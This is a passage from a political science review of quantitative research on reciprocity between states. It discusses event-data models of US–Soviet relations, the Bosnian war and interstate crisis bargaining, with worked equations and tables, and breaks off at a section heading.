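- **Uneven reporting:** They randomly thinned out one type of event at a time, to imitate biased news coverage. With half of a type gone, the median change in a pair's shared influence was 0.03.
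- **Spacing:** They built the runs from every second, third, fourth or fifth day instead of every day. The main results on behaviour after cooperation and conflict stayed the same.
- **Chance:** They shuffled the dates of one state's scores and repeated the test. The correlations all fell below 0.1, well short of 0.25.

The last check rules out pure chance but not a shared trend, because shuffling a series destroys every pattern in it, including slow changes over months or years. If a new trade agreement gradually improved both states' scores, the real series could pass the test and the shuffled one would fail, even if neither government was responding to the other. Shifting one series by a year or two would have been a stricter test, because each series would have kept its slow changes.

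For these reasons, the study gives stronger evidence that many pairs of states behave in linked ways than that reciprocity makes them cooperate. Frank and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a widespread mechanism for achieving international cooperation, but their comparison can't establish this, because an alliance or heavy trade could produce both closely linked behavior and cooperation.

### Allowing for third parties

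Frank and colleagues tested each pair separately, but they also found 15 three-way loops in the network of influence. A researcher who tests pairs separately can mistake a shared reaction to a third state for reciprocity, as Goldstein and Freeman had warned, and can also miss a response when the provocation involved someone else. In February 2010, for example, Chinese verbal hostility towards the United States rose sharply, probably because the Obama administration had announced arms sales to Taiwan. An event record of the sale would list Taiwan as the target, so a researcher with only US–China data might see unprovoked Chinese hostility.

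In *Relax, Tensors Are Here*, Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2015) give this example and propose a way to study the whole network. They used monthly ICEWS counts for the 50 countries with the largest economies from 2001 to 2014. These countries form 2,450 directed pairs, and an ordinary VAR that let every pair affect every other would need about 6 million coefficients for each type of action, too many to estimate from any collection of monthly data.

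They reduced the number of coefficients by assuming that influence between pairs depends on how far one country follows another's actions and how far the treatment one country receives follows the treatment another receives. For instance, the effect of US behaviour towards Iran on British behaviour towards Syria is the product of Britain's tendency to follow the United States and Syria's tendency to be treated like Iran. This requires only two tables of 50 by 50 countries, or 5,000 coefficients in total.

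They also added terms for three more direct effects: a state's own earlier behaviour towards the same target, the target's earlier behaviour towards it, and the ties that both have with other countries. They estimated cooperation and conflict separately, so a positive reciprocal effect in the conflict model means that conflict led to more conflict. This avoids the uncertainty about direction in cross mapping.

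A state's own earlier behaviour was the strongest predictor for every type of action. The reciprocal effects were also positive and precisely estimated in every case, and some were about as large as the effects of a state's own past. States responded in the same form, but they also answered words with deeds and deeds with words. Shared ties with other countries mattered much less, with a small effect on verbal cooperation and no identifiable effect on conflict.

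This is the clearest evidence of reciprocity across many states, because it holds after allowing for third parties. But Minhas and colleagues used counts of events, which rise when reporters pay more attention to a relationship. If a crisis keeps two countries in the news for several months, the counts in both directions will rise together, and the model may count some of that rise as reciprocity. Minhas and colleagues also checked the model's errors only on the data they had used to fit it. The model fitted relations involving France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States least well.

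A later model gave a less certain result on retaliation. Minhas and Hoff (2025), in *Decomposing Network Influence*, studied monthly material conflict between countries from 2005 to 2012. In outline, their equation is:

log of expected hostile acts by A towards B = θ₁ × A's hostile acts towards B last month + θ₂ × B's hostile acts towards A last month + other features of the pair + influence of third parties

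The first coefficient measures inertia and the second measures retaliation, like a and b in the response equation. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, each coefficient works as a multiplier. The coefficient for a pair of democracies was −0.53, which multiplies the expected number of hostile acts by about 0.59, so two democracies had about 41 per cent less conflict than other pairs that matched them on everything else in the equation.

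Conflict by a state in one month was associated with more conflict by the same state in the next. Retaliation also had a positive effect, but Minhas and Hoff describe it as "imprecisely measured", so it is unclear how much an attack in one month raised the number of attacks in return in the next. The difference from the 2015 result may come from the sample, which was no longer limited to the 50 largest economies, or from the added controls for distance, alliances, trade and friendly statements. Material conflict is also rarer than verbal conflict, so there are fewer events from which to estimate an effect. A monthly model cannot detect retaliation within the same month.

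Minhas and Hoff found clearer evidence of states joining their allies' conflicts. A state tended to direct more conflict at countries that its allies had been fighting the month before. It also tended to follow states with which it had exchanged friendly statements into conflict, but not its trading partners. An attack can therefore draw a response from a state that was not its target, which a study of only the attacker and target would leave out.

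Minhas and Hoff fitted the model to earlier months and checked its forecasts for later months against what happened. They report that it forecast conflict significantly better than existing methods. This supports including third parties, but because the comparison is between whole models, it does not show how much knowing about B's last attack improves a forecast of A's next one.

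## The case against: routine, expectations and slow adjustment

Minhas and colleagues studied 50 countries at once and found that a state's own past actions best predicted what it did next. Several earlier studies of the superpowers found no sign that either reacted to the other.

### Arms spending and recorded events

Most of these null results come from research on arms races or military budgets, which accounts for five of the six entries under "no reciprocity" in the table that Crescenzi and colleagues take from Goldstein and Freeman. In 1981, for example, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward examined the military spending of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, while Stephen Majeski and David Jones tested models of arms races. The sixth entry is a 1975 study by George Duncan and Randolph Siverson, who used records of events to study relations between China and India. Studies of US–Soviet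 events found more evidence of reciprocity. The table lists Ward's 1982 study under reciprocity as a general norm and Dixon's under reciprocity among some states.

Military spending is a poor measure of how states respond to each other in the short term. Governments usually set budgets once a year and order weapons that take many years to build, so a budget may reflect what planners expect of a rival in the next decade. A study of 1948–78 also has only about 30 yearly spending figures for each country, compared with more than 370 monthly scores from event data. The null results on arms are therefore weak evidence of how states respond to threats and protests. The case against reciprocity in those exchanges depends on other explanations for why two rivals are hostile at the same time.

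### Routine

One explanation is bureaucratic routine. A navy patrols a disputed sea on a fixed schedule, and a foreign ministry issues the same protest whenever an old quarrel comes up. Two governments that work this way can stay hostile for years without either reacting to the other. In that case, the response equation has a large inertia coefficient a and a response coefficient b of zero.

The Soviet government of the early 1980s seemed to fit this description. Seweryn Bialer, a specialist on Soviet politics, wrote in 1981 that more officials were taking part in foreign policy and that decisions had come to depend more on consensus. A government that needs many offices to agree will find it hard to change course every month.

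Schneider and colleagues also found that American behaviour explained little of Soviet behaviour under some US presidents. After they corrected for inertia, American behaviour accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in Soviet behaviour under Truman, between 11 and 28 per cent under Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nixon, Ford and Reagan, 5 per cent under Carter and close to zero under Johnson.

But even when Schneider and colleagues used earlier Soviet behaviour as well as American behaviour to predict what the Soviet Union did each month, they could account for only 5 per cent of the variation under Johnson and 12 per cent under Carter. Most of what the Soviet Union did from month to month in those years was neither a reaction to recent American behaviour nor a repetition of its own earlier behaviour.

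Routine may matter more for hostility than for cooperation. Ward's 1982 study, as Crescenzi and colleagues summarise it, found that conflict between the superpowers was more routine than cooperation, because past conflict had a longer influence. If that is right, hostility can continue largely on its own, while cooperation takes more effort to maintain.

However, a large inertia coefficient is weak evidence of bureaucratic routine. A border dispute, a long war or a hostile ideology would also make this month's behaviour resemble last month's. And if two states are hostile for years, their past scores move together, so it is hard to separate what one state did out of habit from what it did because the other was still hostile.

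### Expectations

Some political scientists think that states do react to each other, but to the moves they expect rather than the ones that have just happened. This view borrows the idea of rational expectations from economics, which holds that people use all the information they have when they forecast, so they still make mistakes but don't repeat the same one consistently. A government that forecasts this way prepares for a rival's move before it comes, and changes course afterwards only if the move surprises it.

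A simple equation captures the idea:

A(t) = c + p·F(t) + s·[B(t−1) − F(t−1)]

F(t) is A's forecast of B's behaviour in the current period, and p measures how strongly A acts on that forecast. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what B did last period and what A had expected. The coefficient s measures how strongly A responds to the surprise. In the invented sequence below, c is 0 and p and s are both 0.8.

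| Month | A's forecast of B | B's behaviour | A's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −8 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

In the first five months, A foresees everything B does. A's average score is −4 both in the months that follow a quiet month (months 2 and 3) and in those that follow a hostile one (months 4 and 5). A researcher looking for a delayed response in these months would find none, although A matches 80 per cent of B's hostility. The surprise attack in month 6 is the only action that A answers a month later.

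Foresight can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose state A learned in month 2 that state B would attack in month 3, and immediately sent troops to the border. A's hostility would come first in the record, so an analyst using a Granger test might conclude that A had influenced B.

John Williams and Michael McGinnis applied this idea to the US–Soviet arms race in 1988 and called such behaviour "sophisticated reaction". *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry* (McGinnis and Williams 1989) used VAR to study the two countries' military spending and diplomatic hostility, together with the size of the US economy. In this account, the forecasts come from officials and politicians who disagree about policy, rather than from a single planner. Each has a reason to find out what the rival will do, and they use this information, along with estimates of what the arms race will cost,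 to argue for their own proposals. McGinnis and Williams concluded that the resulting policies came close to those of a single rational state.

They also simulated a wide range of shocks and found that the rivalry remained stable. After a shock, each country's military spending rose and fell in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter. The two countries could therefore be out of step even when adjusting to the same event, which makes it hard to detect a simple reply by one to the other.

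In a later paper, *The Dimension of Superpower Rivalry*, Williams and McGinnis (1992) treated the security policies of both states as products of one "rivalry system" and looked for a single hidden factor behind military spending and diplomatic hostility on both sides. If such a factor drives both, they argued, it is misleading to ask how much of the arms race came from inside each country and how much from its rival.

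*Domestic Politics and US Foreign Policy* reports tests that fit a theory of rational expectations, with international politics as the main influence on US behaviour during the Cold War. The results contradict many scholars' earlier conclusion that domestic factors strongly influenced how belligerent the United States was. They also count against pure routine, since a government that merely repeated its past behaviour would not be responding to international politics.

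But nobody observed the governments' forecasts. In a VAR, a surprise is whatever the equation failed to predict, but a government with spies and diplomats may have seen it coming. A missing response could mean that state A forecast state B's behaviour correctly or that it ignored B. Much of the evidence also concerns military spending, where planning ahead matters most. Governments have less chance to forecast a border clash or an angry speech.

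### Slow adjustment

In 1990 Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward offered another explanation, using data on the United States, the Soviet Union and China. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Rajmaira and Ward argued that scholars often called reciprocity a lasting norm but tested for it by looking for immediate replies. The two doubted that slow-moving foreign ministries could answer each act as it came, and thought a norm might instead set broad limits on how hostile or friendly states were over many years.

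They found no evidence of short-term reciprocity, contradicting Ward's own earlier work. Each state's past behaviour towards its rival explained more of what it did next than its rival's behaviour did. But the rivals' levels of conflict and cooperation still moved together over the long run. A crisis could disrupt a pair's normal relationship for a while, but the two states then returned to it.

The statistical name for this return is error correction. In its simplest form, the equation is:

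change in A(t) = −g·[A(t−1) − k − m·B(t−1)] + h·change in B(t−1) + e(t)

The term in brackets is the "error", the gap between A's previous score and the score that normally goes with B's. The numbers k and m determine that normal score, and g is the share of the gap that A closes in each period. The coefficient h measures any further short-term reaction to a change in B's behaviour. Slow adjustment means g is above zero but small, while h is close to zero.

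A state that adjusts slowly reacts little to a brief crisis but eventually follows a lasting change. Suppose that k is 0, m is 1, g is 0.1 and h is 0, and that both states have settled at −10. If B drops to −20 for one month and then returns to −10, A falls only to −11 before it starts to recover. If B instead improves to 0 and stays there, A reaches −9 after a month and about −2.8 after a year.

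This is less of a break with reciprocity than it seems. When h is zero, rearranging the equation gives:

A(t) = g·k + (1 − g)·A(t−1) + g·m·B(t−1) + e(t)

This has the same form as the basic response equation. In the example, inertia is 0.9 and the response is 0.1, which is close to the mix of strong inertia and weak reciprocity that Goldstein described in 1995. The important difference is that a shock has a permanent effect, because 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1 and the pair has no fixed level to return to. If both states follow this equation, a single hostile act worth −10 eventually leaves each of them 5 points more hostile. If inertia and response add up to less than 1, the effect fades.

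The normal relationship between two states doesn't have to be equal. Leaving aside the influence of past behaviour, Rajmaira and Ward found that the Soviet Union tended to direct more conflict at the United States than it received. In 1997 Rajmaira reported that in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, which many people describe as tit-for-tat, long memories shaped each side's expectations of the other more than recent exchanges did. On this evidence, a single friendly gesture would achieve little, and she suggested that the two countries start by cooperating on less important matters.

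However, two series can move together for reasons unrelated to a norm. Rajmaira and Ward linked the easing of the superpower rivalry after the 1950s to the superpowers' growing ties with other states. If those ties made both superpowers less hostile, their scores would have improved together, and a test for error correction could be positive even if neither government was trying to match the other.

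### What changed after 1985

A single coefficient for the whole Cold War can hide large changes in how the superpowers treated each other. Ward and Rajmaira (1992) therefore allowed the coefficients to vary when they studied US–Soviet events from 1948 to 1988. In outline, this changes the response equation to:

A(t) = c + a(t)·A(t−1) + b(t)·B(t−1) + e(t)

Ward and Rajmaira called a(t) "memory" and b(t) "reactivity". They found a marked shift in both conflict and cooperation after Gorbachev came to power. But during the 1980s the United States had become much less inclined to return friendly Soviet moves, a decline Goldstein's 1991 article also found. Relations improved while this kind of American reciprocity was weakening, which is hard to reconcile with the view that prompt rewards from Washington kept Soviet cooperation going.

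Schneider and colleagues found a lasting step change in Soviet behaviour but no separate effect of Gorbachev's initiatives. They also tested a model in which the improvement built up gradually, but it worked only if they left out US behaviour, and even then the score settled within eight months. No other change of Soviet leader had a permanent effect.

Some scholars credit American pressure for the shift. Schneider and colleagues tested whether US behaviour became more hostile when Reagan took office in January 1981. They found no significant change, because relations had already worsened in the second half of Carter's term. They left open how much American pressure contributed to the shift.

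The speed of the Soviet change counts against several explanations. Bureaucratic routine would not make policy friendlier overnight, and a state that closes a tenth of the gap each month would need about two years to close nine-tenths of it. A single factor behind both superpowers' behaviour also fits poorly, since the Soviet score rose by more than American behaviour could explain. Rational expectations can explain the change more easily, because a new leader who foresaw the cost of continuing the arms race could have changed policy at once. Direct reaction does not explain the change, since no American act matched it.

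The date is also in some doubt. Michael MccGwire, a specialist on Soviet military policy, placed the real turning point in the first half of 1987. The recorded events improved before that, so either Soviet conduct changed before the thinking behind it did, or the two methods measured different things.

### How the reciprocity side replies

Goldstein and Freeman accept that routine matters, and find much of it themselves, but they dispute that routine or expectations can replace reciprocity. They blame earlier studies' failure to find reciprocity on faulty equations, poor measurements and the neglect of China. If random miscoding blurs real responses, as Goldstein argued, a researcher with bad data might find no reciprocity even if one state had responded to the other every time.

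This reply works better against the early studies than against Rajmaira and Ward, who included China and still found no short-term reciprocity. Evidence from outside the Cold War triangle is a stronger reply. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, so a null result for the superpowers would not show that other states fail to react.

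Supporters of reciprocity can also argue that even a weak monthly response may strongly affect policy. Crescenzi and colleagues report that in Goldstein's 1995 model, partial reciprocity encouraged cooperation nearly as well as full reciprocity in most situations resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma. Great powers expect to deal with each other for a long time, so a small penalty, repeated often enough, can outweigh what a government gains by cheating.

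Some answers also come too late for the usual tests to detect. The United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics in 1980, and the Soviet Union boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics in 1984. The second boycott looks like a clear answer in kind, but the Soviet government had to wait four years for the opportunity, so an equation with only a few monthly lags would miss the connection.

### What would separate the explanations

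The explanations differ in what they predict A will do after B acts, depending on whether A expected the act and whether B's behaviour has changed permanently.

| Explanation | After a hostile act A foresaw | After a hostile act that surprised A | After a lasting change by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | No change | No change | No change |
| Expectations | No further change, since A has already acted | Prompt answer | Prompt answer, then a new steady level |
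| Slow adjustment | Slight change | Slight change | Gradual move to a new level |
| Direct reciprocity | Prompt answer | Prompt answer | Prompt answer, repeated each period |

The best test of whether states act from routine is how they respond to an unexpected act. The US government could hardly have foreseen that the Soviet Union would shoot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, in September 1983. According to Schneider and colleagues, US behaviour towards the Soviet Union was more hostile that month than in any other month of Reagan's presidency. Routine and slow adjustment can't easily explain this, but the expectations account and direct reciprocity both predict it.

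To separate those two, a researcher needs an act that the other side foresaw. NATO's deployment of new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983 seems suitable, because the alliance had announced the plan four years earlier. Yet the Soviet government walked out of the missile talks in Geneva only when the deployment began, which looks like a direct reaction to something it had long expected. But Soviet leaders may have hoped until the end that public protest would stop the missiles, in which case their arrival was still partly a surprise.

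Event data cannot establish what Soviet leaders expected. To do that, researchers would need intelligence estimates or minutes of meetings from before the deployment, and they would need similar records for many other acts to say which explanation holds in general.

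## The case that some states yield to force: Bosnia and crisis bargaining

Routine, expectations and slow adjustment can explain why a state might not answer hostility promptly, but not why it would give way. Yet a government that threatens sanctions or air strikes usually expects the target to give way, a response that makes coefficient b negative in the response equation. Goldstein and Freeman found no such inverse response among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but great powers can withstand pressure that smaller states and armed groups cannot. The main evidence from event data that pressure can work comes from the Bosnian war of 1992–95.

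### The dispute over Bosnia

Bosnian Serb forces, with support from Serbia, besieged Sarajevo and seized much of the country after Bosnia became independent in 1992. Outside governments disagreed about how to stop them. Supporters of containment thought the Serb forces would take whatever they could unless outsiders threatened or used force. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed lifting the arms embargo on the Bosnian government and bombing Serb positions. Supporters of accommodation thought force would provoke more fighting and negotiation would work better. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, opposed the American plan partly because Serb forces could retaliate against them.

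Joshua Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse looked for evidence on this dispute in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (1997). Serb forces should have treated Bosnia better after outside powers became more hostile to them if containment was right, or after outside powers became friendlier if accommodation was right.

Goldstein and Pevehouse turned 15,618 machine-coded events into weekly scores for four directed pairs. Two pairs covered relations between Serb forces and the Bosnian government, one in each direction. The other two covered relations between Serb forces and outside powers, including the United States, NATO, European governments and the United Nations. Weekly scores suit a war in which an ultimatum could expire within days.

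### What the Serb forces did

Serb behaviour towards Bosnia moved in the opposite direction to outside behaviour towards the Serbs, so hostility from a third party led to better treatment of Bosnia. This is called an inverse triangular response. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

| Period | Outside powers | Effect on Serb behaviour towards Bosnia | p-value |
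|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier phases | All together | −0.4 and −0.2 | .11 and .07 |
| 1994–95 | United States and NATO | −0.9 | below .006 |
| 1994–95 | European governments and UN | +1.7 | below .001 |

A coefficient of −0.4 means that when the outside powers' score towards the Serb forces fell by 10 points, the Serb forces' score towards Bosnia rose by about 4. Neither of the earlier results is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 per cent level. For 1994–95, the combined score for all outside powers showed no clear effect, so Goldstein and Pevehouse split it in two. With the scores separated, Serb forces appeared to treat Bosnia better after hostility from the United States and NATO, but worse after hostility from European governments and the UN.

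The difference may have arisen because NATO had the aircraft to carry out a threat, while the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers whom Serb forces could attack or detain. If so, the result supports the containment view only for outsiders with the means to use force, and the accommodation view for the rest.

The split also complicates the advice to apply pressure. If both groups of outsiders became 10 points more hostile at once, the American and NATO effect would raise the Serb score towards Bosnia by 9 points and the European and UN effect would lower it by 17, leaving Serb forces 8 points more hostile to Bosnia. On these estimates, the best combination would have been American threats with European friendliness, which neither side in the dispute was proposing.

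Goldstein and Pevehouse found no bilateral inverse response, meaning that Serb forces did not become friendlier to a party that had just been hostile to them. Crescenzi and colleagues summarise the study as finding some support for ordinary reciprocity between Serb forces and the outside powers. The outside powers also became more hostile to Serb forces after Serb attacks on Bosnia. NATO pressure could therefore make Serb forces more hostile to NATO and less hostile to Bosnia at the same time.

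During the war, Serb forces sometimes yielded to NATO pressure and sometimes retaliated. In February 1994, after a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave Serb forces ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or place them under UN control. They largely complied. In May 1995, however, NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Serb headquarters at Pale, and Serb forces took more than 300 UN peacekeepers hostage. They also shelled the town of Tuzla, killing 71 people, so this time outside force was followed by worse treatment of both Bosnians and the UN.

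### How secure the Bosnian result is

Goldstein and Pevehouse combined more than 15,000 events into weekly totals and estimated their equations separately for three phases of the war, with 43, 44 and 32 weeks of data. Even with only two lags, an equation for four directed pairs has eight coefficients and a constant, and splitting the outside powers adds more coefficients. With so few weeks of data, a few unusual weeks can change the estimates a great deal.

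The coefficients also changed from phase to phase. Serb forces may have become more responsive to NATO as its threats became more credible, but small samples would also produce unstable estimates. The opposite signs for 1994–95 are a particular reason for caution. The two outside scores probably rose and fell together, because NATO's members included most of the European governments involved and NATO needed UN approval for air strikes. When two scores move together, their estimated coefficients can easily be large and opposite in sign.

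Goldstein and Pevehouse pooled the p-values from the three phases to judge whether the inverse response was real overall. One of these p-values came from the split model, which they had tried only after the combined score showed nothing. The pooled result depends heavily on which figure is used. A standard way to pool p-values is to convert each into a score, positive or negative according to the direction of the effect, and then combine the scores. The table does this for the two earlier results with each of three possible figures for 1994–95, treating the p-values as two-sided and .006 and .001 as exact.

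| Figure used for 1994–95 | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|
| United States and NATO (−0.9) | about .0004 |
| No effect in either direction | about .05 |
| European governments and UN (+1.7) | about .9 |

The inverse response looks almost certain with the American and NATO figure, is borderline with no effect in 1994–95, and disappears with the European and UN figure. It was sensible to look at NATO separately, since it could bomb and the UN mostly could not. But a researcher who divides the data after a null result has more chances to find a pattern, which the p-value does not account for.

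The timing of Serb offensives could also produce a misleading result. Suppose every offensive lasts three weeks and outside powers react only in the third. Serb forces are equally hostile in the second and third weeks, but the fighting stops only after the third, when outside powers have already reacted. In an equation with one lag, outside pressure would appear to end an offensive that was about to end anyway. More lags would help if all offensives lasted equally long, but real offensives vary in length. This is a serious concern in Bosnia because outside powers did tend to become hostile toward Serb forces after attacks.

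The study also leaves out the period of the heaviest air strikes. NATO bombed Serb positions from 30 August to 20 September 1995, Serb forces pulled their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo, and the warring parties reached a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, in November. Supporters of force often cite this sequence, but Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking large areas from Serb forces in the same weeks, so including the period would not have settled how much the bombing achieved. The statistical result mostly concerns threats and limited strikes, so it does not measure the effect of a major air campaign.

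The evidence makes it plausible that American and NATO pressure sometimes restrained Serb attacks on Bosnia, but it is too weak to show how much restraint a given amount of pressure would produce. It is also unclear whether other regional wars follow this pattern, since only a few pairs of states in the Middle East changed their behaviour towards each other after US actions.

### Bullying and reciprocating in crises

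In Bosnia, outsiders pressed one side to stop attacking another, but in most international crises the state that makes the threat is also the one that wants the concession. Russell Leng, a political scientist at Middlebury College, examined such confrontations in his 1993 book *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980*. Leng (1993, *Summary and Conclusion*) describes the realist view that a state succeeds in a crisis by having military power and showing convincingly that it will use it, so that the other side gives way for fear of war. Leng thought that most national leaders held this view, but doubted whether they generally acted on it, or succeeded when they did.

 

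In the early 1960s, scholars argued about crisis tactics mainly from theory. Leng's *Influence Strategies* (1993) singles out two books from those years, Osgood's proposal for GRIT and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling treated conflicts between states as games of strategy that each side tries to win. Later researchers compared the two approaches with records of what states had done.

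Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, used event data from 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century, each between two sides. They sorted the states' behaviour into four strategies. Suppose a state demands that its rival withdraw troops, and the rival refuses:

- **Bullying:** the state makes a harsher threat, and keeps raising the pressure until the rival complies.
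- **Appeasing:** it offers the rival more.
- **Reciprocating:** it answers the refusal firmly, but returns any conciliatory move.
- **Trial-and-error:** it drops the approach that has just failed and tries another, keeping whatever works.

Leng and Wheeler found that reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bullying opponent. If states generally yielded to force, bullying should have done best. But the study's standard counts a compromise as a success, so a leader who wanted the rival to capitulate completely, and was willing to risk war for it, might still prefer to bully.

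Leng's later study of crises between 1816 and 1980, *Reciprocating Influence Strategies* (1993), agrees with this result. He reports that states tended to answer both threats and conciliatory moves in kind, and that those that reciprocated were the most successful at reaching peaceful outcomes. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, he also found that states reciprocated coercion more strongly than cooperation. A state that opens with threats should therefore expect threats in return more often than concessions.

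*Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng 1993) found that the success of a reciprocating strategy depended on showing resolve first, then combining firmness with flexibility and stating intentions openly. Paul Huth's 1988 study of deterrence, which Crescenzi and colleagues also review, supports a similar "firm-but-flexible" approach, in which the defender refuses repeated demands but offers to match any concession. This lets the attacker back down without losing face.

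### What the crisis studies can establish

Both of Leng's samples consist of disputes that had already become serious. If a state threatened its rival and the rival gave in at once, there might have been no serious dispute to study. The samples may therefore omit some of the cases in which force worked best, making bullying look less effective than it is. They may also omit cases in which a quiet concession settled the dispute early.

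The course of a dispute can also shape a state's strategy. A government whose rival refuses every offer may turn to increasingly harsh threats, and a researcher would then code its strategy as bullying. If war follows, the rival's stubbornness may have caused both the threats and the war. A government that gets a concession after its first threat has no reason to escalate, so it may never be coded as a bully.

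In Leng's article, democracies were the most likely to reciprocate, either when defending the status quo or after a sudden move had changed it in their favour. Such states needed only to keep what they already had, which is usually easier than making a rival give something up. Part of their success may therefore have come from their position rather than their strategy.

The outcome also depended on the other side's strategy. Two reciprocating states can settle a crisis once either makes a conciliatory move, but they can also keep returning each other's threats. When a reciprocating state faces a bully, it meets each new threat firmly, and the bully has to either fight or change its strategy. Leng and Wheeler found that reciprocating had an advantage against bullies, which suggests that some bullies gave way when met with firmness.

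A threat that works may still cause problems later for the state that made it. In a 1983 study of successive crises, which Crescenzi and colleagues summarise, Leng found that leaders tended to repeat a strategy that had worked. Leaders whose strategy had failed tended to be more coercive the next time, at least when the two sides had similar military strength. A state that forces an equal to back down may thus win one crisis but face a more coercive rival in the next, an effect that a study of only the first crisis would miss.

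More recently, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of cases, 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*. They divided the opening of each crisis into three moves: the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. They asked whether violence or restraint at one move made violence more likely at the next.

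Adversaries were more likely to reciprocate both escalation and restraint when neither grave damage nor a state's existence was at stake. Beardsley and colleagues conclude that "escalate-to-de-escalate" strategies, in which a state raises the level of force to make its opponent back down, are unlikely to work in such crises. This does not mean that escalation works when the stakes are high, because a state fighting for its survival has more reason to resist, even if it may also have more reason to give way to a stronger opponent.

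They also explain why the same act can have opposite effects. A violent move may convince an opponent that the attacker is strong and determined, and so give it a reason to back down. But the move may also suggest that the attacker would not keep a promise to stop, so a concession would only invite further demands. The opponent's citizens and allies may also oppose backing down under attack, fearing it would encourage more challenges. Restraint is risky too, because an opponent may mistake it for weakness. Challengers did best with non-violent moves when they were visibly strong, which suggests that a strong state can gain from its power without using violence.

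### Third-party pressure and direct attack

The Bosnian result and the crisis studies are easier to reconcile once the two kinds of response have separate coefficients. For Serb behaviour towards Bosnia, a simplified equation is:

S(t) = c + a·S(t−1) + b·B(t−1) + w·P(t−1) + e(t)

S is the Serb forces' behaviour towards Bosnia, and B and P are the behaviour of the Bosnian government and the outside powers towards the Serb forces. The coefficient b measures the response to a direct opponent, and w the response to a third party. The evidence for yielding in Bosnia concerns w. Goldstein and Pevehouse found no inverse response for b, the coefficient that matters when one rival attacks another.

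There are good reasons for w and b to differ. Serb forces could satisfy NATO by pulling guns back from Sarajevo, without giving NATO any territory or becoming friendlier to it. A state that yields to a direct rival usually makes that rival stronger, and the rival can use the gain to demand more. Serb forces also could not threaten to match the damage from NATO bombing, because the cities of NATO members were out of their reach. Two rivals of similar strength can each hurt the other, which makes retaliation more useful to both.

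Third-party pressure can be a form of reciprocity. Outside powers tended to become hostile to the Serb forces after attacks on Bosnia, and NATO stated in its 1994 ultimatum what the Serb forces had to do to avoid being bombed. In Leng and Wheeler's terms, this is closer to reciprocating than to bullying, because the threat depended on Serb conduct and compliance would end it. An unprovoked attack gives the target no comparable way to stop the hostility. If Serb forces did yield to NATO, that is better evidence that conditional threats by a stronger outsider work than that attacking a rival makes it give way.

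## How strong the response is, and when hostility goes unanswered

A state that neither gives way to force nor matches it can return part of the hostility it receives or leave a hostile act unanswered. Studies of the superpowers and of Latin America find a good deal of both. The size of the response matters to a government considering a hostile act, because a rival that returns a tenth of the hostility it receives is less of a risk than one that returns all of it.

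### Less than a tit for a tat

Goldstein found weak responses and strong inertia among the great powers, which Crescenzi and colleagues described as returning less than a tit for a tat. It was not obvious that such a partial response would deter anyone. Goldstein examined this question in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, using a formal model of relations between the United States and China.

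Goldstein's model lets a state choose any point on a scale from cooperation to conflict, rather than only cooperate or defect as in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. It also lets the other side return only a fraction of each move. Because he already had evidence of how great powers respond, Goldstein could treat the problem as one state's choice of policy, rather than a game in which both sides plan against each other. He also varied the payoffs, from Harmony, where cooperating is always best, to Deadlock, where both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

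Limited reciprocity proved "surprisingly effective" in creating the conditions for cooperation across a range of payoffs. Crescenzi and colleagues credit the long future that great powers expect to share. A simpler, invented example shows why this matters. Suppose each point of cooperation costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. A state that withholds one point saves 1 now. Its partner withholds a fraction b of a point in the next period, and the partner's inertia a prolongs the punishment. If the state values each period at δ times the one before, withholding doesn't pay when:

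3·b·δ ÷ (1 − a·δ) > 1

| Value of the next period relative to this one (δ) | Smallest b that deters, no inertia | Smallest b that deters, inertia of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

A small expected penalty is enough to deter a government that cares about the next period almost as much as this one, especially if its partner is slow to return to normal. This inertia makes a weak response effective, even though it can look like a failure to respond. Deterring a government that expects to lose power soon takes a much stronger response, a point that Crescenzi and colleagues also draw from Goldstein's model.

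The reasoning fails in Deadlock, because a state loses little when the other side stops cooperating. Crescenzi and colleagues cite a 1985 article in which George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson found reciprocal strategies ineffective in Deadlock arms races. The reasoning is also weak when an act could cripple the rival, since the attacker may not expect the rival to be able to punish it later.

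Goldstein's model is also not the only one consistent with the historical record. Langlois and Langlois (1996), in *Rationality in International Relations*, built a different model around what they called "countervailing strategies" and found it compatible with US–Chinese relations from the early 1970s to the late 1980s.

A weak response may also make it easier to build trust, an advantage that these payoffs leave out. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which strong reciprocity encourages cooperation in the short term but makes trust harder to build. Even a hostile state will cooperate if it expects prompt punishment otherwise, so cooperation reveals little about a state's intentions. With weaker reciprocity, cooperation is a more credible sign of goodwill, but hostile states cooperate less in the meantime.

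### How a weak response adds up

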